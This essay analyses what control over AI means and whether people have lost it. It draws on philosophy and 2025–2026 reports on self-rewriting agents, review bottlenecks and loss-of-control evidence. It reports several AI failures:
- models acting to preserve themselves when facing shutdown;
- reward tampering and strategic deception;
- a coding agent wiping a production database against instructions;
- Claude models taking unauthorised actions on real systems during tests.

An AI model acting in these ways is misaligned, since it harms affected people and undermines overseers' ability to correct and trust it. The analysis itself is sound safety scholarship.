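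A self-set goal would need more. Hakli and Mäkelä quote the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values. Their example is a robot that gets bored with factory work and takes up mathematics. A more realistic case might be a coding agent whose goal is to pass as many tests as possible. It notices that its changes make the software harder for people to maintain, decides that maintainability matters more, and accepts lower scores. It keeps to that decision with other users, and would reconsider it if given a good reason.

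By this standard, the coding problems that Absolute Zero generates for itself are not self-set goals, because they are means to a target that people chose. Shao and colleagues' coding agent also did not set itself a new goal when it began to refuse fewer harmful requests, since there is no sign that it weighed any reasons.

A goal can be self-set even if outside influences helped shape it. The mercenary's unease about killing must also have come from somewhere, perhaps his mother or human nature. His new life was his own because he could use one part of his inheritance to criticise another. Researchers could test an AI system for the same ability by giving it good reasons to abandon a goal, when nothing in its training had rewarded doing so, and checking whether the new goal lasted across tasks and users. A positive result would impress many compatibilists, but an incompatibilist would still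 want to know whether the system could have decided otherwise.

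## What control is and whether it survives fast, unpredictable change

Whether a system has its own goals is a poor guide to whether people control it. An employer can direct an employee who has her own goals, but nobody can direct a volcano, which has none. Whether people control a system depends on what control is, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on losing control of AI for never defining it.

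### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can win a fair lottery reliably. The degree of reliability required depends on the context. An engineer may want a machine to work 95% of the time, while a traveller may want to be sure of arriving unless something extraordinary happens.

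The one who sets the goals may be a person, a company, a state or a looser group such as a research community. Each needs some system for achieving them, as a delivery company needs trucks, drivers and schedules. Chin and colleagues then list four requirements for being in control:

- Goal-setting: one must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can book a later flight and save the holiday. A tourist who refuses to change plans may lose both the flight and the holiday.
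- A working control loop: the system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result.
- Enough variety of response: the system can cope with the size, number and speed of the disturbances it meets. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard and still fail because its thermostat reads the temperature once a year.
- Aligned subgoals: the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. A driver who steals a truck and its load is in control of his own plan, but the company has lost control of its deliveries.

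On this definition, control always belongs to someone and holds at some level, so a claim that control was lost is incomplete unless it includes who lost it and over what. In Chin and colleagues' Titanic example, if the iceberg had flooded only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but not of the ship. It flooded five, and the ship sank. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the company could have lost the ship and still brought its passengers to New York. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

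People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts. Official definitions tend to be narrower. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is concerned with people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company could keep that ability over every model it uses and still fail to get what it wants from them.

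Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering, in which a controller's job is to keep a system within set limits. The method suits a chemical plant, where engineers know which pressures are dangerous, and it can be applied without asking whether anyone directs each movement inside the plant. But their analysis does not yet fully cover AI systems that recursively improve themselves or modify their own training or architecture.

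A weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is that someone who gives up every goal that has become difficult may count as being in control, because they will reliably achieve the few that are left. Chin and colleagues guard against this by treating it as a failure when people replace productive goals with worse ones. But they define a worse goal as one that is unattainable or threatens a higher-level goal, so this safeguard may miss people who lower their higher-level goals too.

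### Guidance control

Chin and colleagues' definition applies to a burglar as well as to a surgeon, and it can't be used to determine when someone who has control is answerable for the result. Philosophers of moral responsibility have a notion of control designed for that purpose. The best-known version comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 distinguished guidance control from regulative control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain in *Responsibility beyond Control* that only regulative control includes the power to do something else or bring about a different result.

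Suppose a learner driver turns right because she wants to go to the station. Her instructor has a second steering wheel and would force the car to the right if she tried to go left. She can't go left, so she lacks regulative control over the car's direction. But she steers it herself, for her own reasons, and the instructor never intervenes, so she has guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires this second kind of control.

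One of the two conditions for guidance control is that the process leading to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that it leads the agent to recognise good reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. A man with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and recognise that he should go outside to help, but be unable to act on that reason because of his phobia.

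The other condition is that the process is the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it. They see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion fail this condition. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she knowingly chose a random procedure and cannot blame the coin for the result.

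### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended guidance control to machines that act without human intervention. They treat such a machine as part of the process by which people act, as if the decision ran through the person and the machine together. "Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into two requirements for it:

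- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: what the system does traces back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have, and who can also understand that others may justifiably hold her to account for them.

Tracking depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, and a good record does not establish that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a weapon tracks the presence of children only if it would detect them when they were present and would not report them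 when they were absent.

Tracing resembles the way people judge a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. For machines, the tracing condition requires one person to understand both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for its use. The condition is not met if different people each have only part of that understanding. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

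These conditions explain why having a human "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes nothing to tracking. The conditions also do not require someone to approve every action. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it drove only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

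### A system that has rewritten itself

Suppose an engineer studies an AI customer service agent in March and learns when and why it grants refunds. By June, the agent has rewritten its instructions and tools several hundred times, and nobody has studied it since March.

The agent may still meet the tracking condition, which doesn't require a system to stay the same. The changes may have made the agent better at recognising customers who deserve a refund. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and the March tests were of an earlier version. The agent's recent record doesn't settle the matter either. If the agent has learned to pursue good ratings, as agents did in Shao and colleagues' experiment, it will seem to work well as long as the customers who give good ratings are mostly the ones who deserve refunds,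 and the wolf program worked well for a similar reason.

Tracing is harder. The engineer understands the agent as it was in March. A manager chose to let it rewrite itself, so its behaviour in June may trace back to her as the crash traces back to the driver's drinking. That may be enough to make her answerable, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm. A manager who knows only that the agent has changed can do little to prevent harm except stop the agent.

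However, the tracing condition requires only that someone be able to understand the system. A company may meet it before anyone has read the latest changes, if it keeps every version, records the reason for each change and employs someone with the time and skill to study them. It probably doesn't meet the condition if it keeps only the current version or if nobody has time to look. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots have a duty to check, or have others check, that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Each check of a system that rewrites itself becomes less informative as the changes accumulate.

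The political philosopher Robert Goodin describes a duty that suits this situation. According to van de Poel and Sand, he says that a person who must see to it that something happens has to make sure some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and alter or replace it if it does not. How often she must check depends on how fast the process can change.

Some knowledge does not go out of date. If a separate payment system rejects any refund above £50, and the agent cannot alter that system, the engineer knows in June as well as in March that the agent cannot pay anyone £5,000 in one go. She does not know whether it will pay £50 to a thousand people who are owed nothing, so a daily cap on total refunds would be a useful second limit. Such limits are a form of indirect control, which works through earlier or standing choices, such as design, approval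 or shutdown, without steering each act.

### Whose reasons a system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open what kind of reasons a system should track. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two kinds. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

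Later writers had mostly interpreted tracking in terms of motivating reasons. One group, for example, held that if a vehicle fully responds to its drivers' intentions, they are fully responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on responding to good reasons. A drug addict acts on strong desires and on accurate beliefs about how to satisfy them, but she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. On this view, a system should track normative reasons, even when they conflict with its operator's intentions.

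Tracking normative reasons makes it hard to decide who is responsible, because on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The fact that braking would save a life is then as much the designer's reason as the driver's, so tracking it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking to determine what the system should respond to, and tracing alone to determine who is in control and responsible.

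This refinement changes the verdict on some cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon would presumably fail the tracking condition, though she would still count as responsible under the tracing condition. His reading also implies, oddly, that a machine could track normative reasons better by disobeying a mistaken operator, who might reasonably say that she was not in control of it. That is a good reason to keep asking, as Chin and colleagues do, who has control and over what.

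Under Veluwenkamp's refinement, an owner doesn't necessarily control an agent that rewrites itself just because it still does what she intends. Her beliefs about the agent may be out of date if it has changed since she last inspected it.

### The argument from unpredictability

People often infer a lack of control directly from a lack of prediction:

1. Nobody can predict what the system will do.
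2. To control something, a person must be able to predict what it will do.
3. Therefore nobody controls the system.

Prediction is not sufficient for control, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it. Whether prediction is necessary depends on the meaning of "what it will do". The phrase could refer to each separate action, or only to whether the results will stay within the range that someone wants. The first premise is plausible if the phrase refers to individual actions, but the second is plausible only if it refers to the range of results.

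A programmer can write a chess engine that beats her. She can't predict all its moves, because if she could, she could play as well as it does. But she can predict that it will make legal moves and usually beat her, and if her goal was to build a strong player, she has achieved it. She has lost control only over a different goal, winning the game herself. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) quotes a passage on whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature. The programmer can do so without knowing which moves the engine will make, because she limited it to moves on a board.

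A dog is less confined, and it learns. Its owner cannot predict which smell it will follow in the park, but she can train it to come when called, keep it on a lead near traffic and put a fence around her garden. Whether she has enough control depends on what is at stake. A dog that comes back nine times out of ten is safe enough in a field but not beside a motorway. She also has two advantages that the owner of an AI agent may lack: people have thousands of years of experience with dogs, and her dog will not grow much stronger or learn to open locks overnight.

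A casino cannot predict or control any single spin of a roulette wheel, but it has excellent control over its yearly profit. On a European wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so a player who bets £1 on red has an 18/37 chance of winning £1 and a 19/37 chance of losing £1. The casino therefore gains an average of 1/37 of a pound, or about 2.7p, per bet. Over a million such bets, each on a separate spin, it can expect to make about £27,000, and luck will typically change that by only about £1,000 in either direction.

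The casino's control depends on the odds staying the same. Suppose the wheel could repaint itself, and one black pocket turned red. Players betting on red would now win 19 times in 37, and the casino would lose 2.7p per bet instead of gaining it. If the staff could see only the results and not the wheel, they would need to watch about 1,400 spins before they could clearly tell the extra reds from luck. If the wheel repainted itself every few hundred spins, it would change again before they had enough evidence. The casino can therefore keep control when the results are unpredictable, but not when the odds change unpredictably and faster than its staff can detect.

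Averages are also little help against a single disaster. The casino can afford to lose any one bet because it limits the stakes. If one spin in a million burned the building down, the casino could be ruined despite a healthy average profit.

An operator can shut down a machine without predicting what it would have done next, but a shutdown switch only lets her stop the machine, not make it do its job well. She must also know when to use the switch, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines, and the machine must not be able to disable it. Even then, she may have reason not to use it. A hospital that relies on a system to schedule its operations may keep it running despite doubts, because stopping it would also harm patients. And a switch cannot reverse what has already happened, such as a payment that the recipient has spent.

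So the argument fails as it stands, but a narrower one holds. People do not control a system with respect to its results if they can neither predict whether those results will stay within the limits they need nor notice and correct a departure before it does serious harm. Self-change matters here because it can alter both the range of results and the time people have to react.

### Giving up control to gain it

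When people automate a task, they give up control over individual actions, often to increase their control over the task. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this the control paradox. In a passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, he writes that to increase or improve control, "we must cede it", because software controls many things better than people do. The Living Library's description of his book includes a political parallel, in which voters hand power to representatives to improve democratic government.

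Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots normally defer to an aircraft's collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, although they can override it. The pilot gives up some control over the aircraft's path and gains control over whether it hits another aircraft. Distinguishing these two levels of control largely resolves the paradox. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about managers, who may have to let skilled staff decide how to solve a complex problem if they want a good solution.

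The exchange can still be bad, because it may benefit one person at another's expense. For example, a delivery company may use a routing and payment algorithm to control its costs, which leaves its drivers without control over their working day. Van de Poel and Sand add that the technologies that give people more control over their surroundings have also produced risks that people can hardly control, such as climate change.

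The case for giving up control also rests on evidence that the machine does the job better. An airline has good grounds to hand over emergency manoeuvres to a tested system. If the system later rewrote how it chose manoeuvres, the airline would have given up the same amount of control but would no longer know whether the system did the job better.

### When changes come faster than reviews

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software also edits its own instructions and tools. It makes one edit every ten minutes, or 144 a day, but the staff can review only 100 a day.

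If edits take effect at once, the number of unreviewed edits in force grows by 44 a day and reaches 1,320 after 30 days, assuming nobody withdraws any. The staff may be excellent, and they could easily have handled an agent that made 90 edits a day. The problem is what Chin and colleagues call insufficient variety. In one of their examples, an organisation can answer one freedom of information request without difficulty but misses the legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. In another, a guard on patrol sees an entrance once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in.

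If each edit has to wait for approval, no unreviewed edit takes effect, but change is slower. At most 100 edits take effect each day, and after 30 days 1,320 are waiting in the queue. A new edit would then wait about 13 days, by which time it might no longer suit the software. The company could avoid the queue by limiting the agent to 100 edits a day. Either way, it keeps control by giving up some of the speed that probably made the agent attractive, and a competitor that skips the reviews will move faster.

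The company might instead let edits take effect at once and have the staff read a random 100 of each day's 144. Suppose three of the day's edits are harmful. The probability that the staff read all three is:

(100/144) × (99/143) × (98/142) ≈ 0.33

So on about two days in three, the staff leave at least one harmful edit unread. The sample is much better for discovering that something is wrong. The staff have about a 97% chance of reading at least one of the three harmful edits, and a reviewer who recognises it as harmful can stop the agent and look for others. Reading the riskiest edits first, such as those that affect payments, may work even better if harmful edits look risky.

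Reviewers can read an agent's edits and often still miss their effects. One edit might let the agent delete unneeded files without asking. Another, made hours later, might classify old backups as unneeded. A reviewer could reasonably approve each edit without noticing that together they let the agent delete the company's old backups. A day's 144 edits form 10,296 pairs, more than anyone will read. Even a single text can have effects that its content does not suggest, as the bug-fixing strategies in Shao and colleagues' experiment seem to have had.

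Testing the whole agent after each batch of edits would catch some of these problems, since it would show the edits' combined effects. But tests also take time, and they can reveal only the failures they happen to provoke. The company could have another AI system review the edits, which would solve the problem of there being too many for people to review. Someone would then have to establish that the reviewing system tracks the right reasons, and the difficulty would recur if that system also rewrites itself.

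The staff who approve every edit are better placed for tracing than the staff who read a sample, but neither group necessarily understands the agent. A company that counts completed reviews could report perfect oversight even if nobody there could predict how the agent would handle an unusual request.

### Control gaps and how to close them

How much control people ought to have is a moral question, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer it with the idea of a control gap, which exists when there is less control than morality requires. In their account, a machine has a control gap if its causal control, its power to act and bring about effects, falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the responsiveness to moral reasons that makes something a moral agent. For example, a self-driving car should brake for a child as reliably as if it understood why the child's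 life matters, though it need not understand this. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had earlier called this standard "guidance control", a term from Fischer and Ravizza.

They measure a control gap by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without an accident, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun suddenly dazzles her has none, however terrible the result. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because society may forgive human weaknesses but not flaws that engineers could have removed. A gap can also be latent, as in a badly designed machine that has not yet met a situation it cannot handle.

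Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. For machines, it falls on the people who make their operation possible, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They propose four ways of fulfilling this duty. Two of them increase the moral control that the machine has or imitates, and the other two reduce the amount it needs:

- Moral agency: developers turn the machine into a moral agent, with moral control of its own.
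- Meaningful human control: operators understand how the machine works and can influence it in the light of the relevant reasons, so that the machine and its operators together act as a moral agent would.
- Safety engineering: technical barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage they do.
- Social control: laws, certification or other rules restrict where and how people may use the machine, such as a rule that drones must keep away from built-up areas.

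Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an artificial agent has a control gap, the people behind it must have failed in their duty. This is easy to accept for a machine that leaves the factory with a fault, but a machine that rewrites itself could be acceptably safe at release and develop a gap months later without its designers touching it. Their claim can still hold if the duty continues after release and includes monitoring for such changes, as Goodin's account of "seeing to it" suggests. It is less convincing if no reasonable amount of monitoring would have revealed the change. But if the designers knew they would be unable to monitor the machine properly, they had a reason not to release it in that form.

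The software agent that makes 144 edits a day shows what each method would involve. Making it a moral agent is not a realistic option at present, and even if it were, someone would have to check that later edits had not undone the change. Meaningful human control would require slowing the agent to a pace its reviewers can follow and giving them time to study how the edits work together. For safety engineering, the company could block any edit that gives the agent new permissions, and keep earlier versions that staff can restore quickly. These barriers have to be outside the code that the agent can edit, or it might remove one while fixing something else. A regulator could also bar such agents from hospital systems and allow them to work on software whose failures are minor and easy to reverse. The agent would be no more predictable, but its mistakes would do less harm.

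## What it means to have lost control, and whether it has happened

People have lost control of something only if they once had it, no longer have it and cannot readily get it back. A woman who leaves her keys on the hall table overnight has not lost them, because she can pick them up in the morning. A company can also have too little control over a machine without having lost any, because it may never have had enough.

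The tense in the claim that people *have* lost control of AI matters too, because it describes a lasting state. A driver who skids on ice and recovers two seconds later lost control of her car, but nobody would say the next day that she has lost it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found this momentary sense in several industries. In aviation, for example, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, which pilots can often correct. Brief losses of control over AI, however many, would not make the claim true, although they might be a warning.

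### Control that people leave unused or give away

A head chef who lets her cooks work all evening without tasting anything still controls the kitchen if she could step in. But an observer can't tell whether she could until she tries, and if she hasn't cooked for ten years, she may find that she can't rescue a sauce. Similarly, a company that says it can switch off an AI system at any time is making a prediction, which deserves more trust if staff have recently switched the system off on a working day and managed without it.

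People also give control away on purpose, as someone does when she sells her car. Delegating a task gives away less, because people can usually take the task back, but they can lose the ability to do so. Suppose a bank delegates its lending decisions to an AI system, and the last employees who know how to assess a borrower then retire. The bank still has the right to take the decisions back, but it might be unable to for some years.

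### Whether there was any control to lose

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) answers no, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He asks who "we" are, since he finds it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. He also denies that engineers design technology from the top down, a belief he calls digital creationism. In his experience, an engineer's tools, libraries and programming languages shape the result more than her deliberate decisions do, and users then determine which products survive.

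Lee borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, and nobody copies a boat that sank on its first voyage, so the sea "fashions the boats". Lee thinks that engineers likewise supply the mutations in an evolutionary process, and that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did. He concludes that people can only nudge technology, through incentives, penalties and public education. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee adds that ethical design decisions give little assurance of good outcomes.

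This is a good argument against the idea that humanity once steered technology as a whole, but it has less force against claims about particular systems. The Breton builder did not direct the fishing fleet's evolution, but he decided how long to make his next boat and could have burned it if he disliked it. As Chin and colleagues argue, control belongs to someone and holds at some level, so a builder can control his boat even if no one controls the fleet. Lee also says that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. If the ship eventually goes where its crew nudges it, the crew controls it, though slowly, so part of the disagreement is about how precise steering must be to count as control.

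His objection is stronger when applied more narrowly. Developers have never been able to specify what a large neural network will do in every situation. If that was their goal, they never gained control, so they could not have lost it. A company that has lost control may be able to restore an old barrier or reload an old version, but one that never had control needs new methods because it has no earlier arrangement to return to.

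### Agency without loss, and loss without agency

Control does not depend on whether the thing controlled has agency. An employer can redirect or dismiss an employee, who is an agent, and the owner of a pocket calculator controls it even though it has no agency.

Loss of control does not require agency either. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread across the early internet to several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. It ran so many copies of itself that many of the machines slowed almost to a halt, which Morris had not intended. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the disruption delayed the message until it was of little use. The worm did not learn, and it had aims only in the loosest sense. Morris lost control of it within hours and never regained it, though the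 people who ran the affected computers regained control of their machines within days.

Published model weights are another example, because nobody can recall them once other people have downloaded them. A company that publishes its weights gives up control deliberately. If the weights were stolen instead, the company would lose control in the ordinary sense, but anyone dealing with the copies would face much the same problem.

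The remaining combination is an AI agent that successfully resists correction. A current system would be an example only if it is an agent, it is really resisting, and the resistance works. Resistance can fail, as when a toddler kicks and screams but his father still gets him into the car.

In one experiment, 16 leading models acted to preserve themselves when they faced shutdown in imaginary crises. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to protect its goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given, or playing a part. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves.

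Uuk and colleagues also distinguish control from alignment, which they define as a system pursuing the objectives that some party intends. They hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control. Evidence that a model has bad tendencies therefore does not by itself show that anyone has lost control of it.

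### Degrees and definitions of loss

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official review of the science. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Uuk and colleagues use the 2025 edition's distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or fear falling behind competitors, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The bank that can no longer assess a borrower is a small example. In active loss, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, whether or not anyone designed them to.

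The 2025 edition reserves the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice covers any loss of the ability to direct a model reliably, even if it is easy to reverse. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, because the user had failed to direct the agent reliably. It does not count under the 2025 edition's definition, because control of the agent was easy to regain.

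A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly, to include any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that replies in French to someone who asked for English. Under the broader definitions, people do lose control of AI every day, but only in the sense that a skidding driver loses control of a car. The popular claim requires a definition closer to the Safety Report's.

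Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment is possible.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They converted each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

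score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and the boundary between deviation and bounded loss, about $1.4 billion, scores 62. Stix and colleagues based that boundary on a US government threshold for an event of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

The degrees are supposed to combine severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot distinguish a terrible accident that ends quickly from a minor nuisance that nobody can stop. If the Morris worm did $10 million of damage, it scores 47 and counts as only a deviation, although its author never regained control of it. The scale measures how much a loss of control costs, which is useful to a government planning for emergencies, but it is a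 poor measure of how complete the loss is.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so none is small enough to count as a deviation. The literature that Stix and colleagues reviewed therefore describes disasters in detail, but not the smaller failures that have already occurred, such as the deleted database.

They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. Since nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen, they think a society that enters this state will very probably face a threat of lost control at some point. It is reasonable to infer that something will go wrong, but that leaves open how bad it will be, and people in a vulnerable state have not yet lost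 control.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that circumstances matter as much as the system does. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called *The Missing Boundary*, in which researchers recorded 1,800 runs of AI agents. They varied how hard they pressed the agent to reach its goal, how far they weakened its constraints, and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents overstepped with real effects only when they had both weak constraints and an opportunity, and they stopped when the researchers restored the constraint. These losses of control were recoverable by design, because someone could always restore the constraint.

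### The experimental evidence up to mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues give the most systematic assessment of whether AI systems have the properties that would make an active and lasting loss of control possible. They drew eight properties from the main theoretical accounts of how it might happen, then collected 19 studies that tested current models for them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 evaluations in all.

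Three of the researchers independently rated each evaluation "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of deception, for example, should detect more than a model repeating phrases from its training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

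A single "insufficient" score made the evidence "speculative". Mostly cautious scores made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the evidence was for or against it, and mostly reasonable scores made it "highly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the evaluations of each property and worked out how the verdicts might have changed if the scorers had been stricter or more lenient.

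| Property | Evaluations | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing an unintended goal that fitted its training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
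| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
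| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The evidence is weak mostly because of the evaluations. None scored "reasonable" for external validity, and only one of the 25 was strong enough for a "highly" verdict, which counted against situational awareness.

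The reward-hacking evidence is typical. In one study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models went on to tamper with their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The result shows that models can generalise from small cheats to a serious one, but not how often they would do so without this unusual training.

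Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation are both rated "weakly plausible", although there are seven evaluations of the first and only one of the second. Uuk and colleagues suspect that the single study of goal misgeneralisation may have observed inconsistent behaviour rather than a new goal. The stricter and more lenient scores are more informative, since only strategic deception remains weakly plausible under strict scoring.

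The assessment is also limited in scope. It examines each property separately, although a model that can detect when people are testing it could also deceive them better. There is no tested account of how the properties combine. The assessment leaves out passive loss of control. It adopts the developer's point of view, so a model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse counts as under control. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and they admit that the scoring was subjective.

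The most serious limitation is that the models assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may always lag behind the newest systems. The finding on situational awareness looks particularly fragile, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

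Better experiments may not close the gap, because responsible researchers cannot release a dangerous system to find out what it would do. Even perfect evidence for all eight properties would show only that a model could escape control, or tends to try. Finding out whether anyone has lost control requires looking at what has happened with systems in use.

### What laboratories and evaluators reported in 2026

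One example comes from the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, whose results it disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

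Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were working in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed some records, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

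These are losses of control in the European sense, since people failed to direct the models reliably. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, they are presumably deviations. They were also momentary, because each test ended, and each left a record that investigators could read. The delay in identifying them is more worrying than how long they lasted. Wiener feared that people would not know when to turn a machine off, and in the January case more than six months passed before anyone at Anthropic identified what the model had done.

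In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these causes is a change that a model made to itself. The incidents therefore support a weak form of the loss thesis, but not the causal thesis that people lose control because AI systems change themselves.

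METR's evidence concerns how secure the remaining control is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

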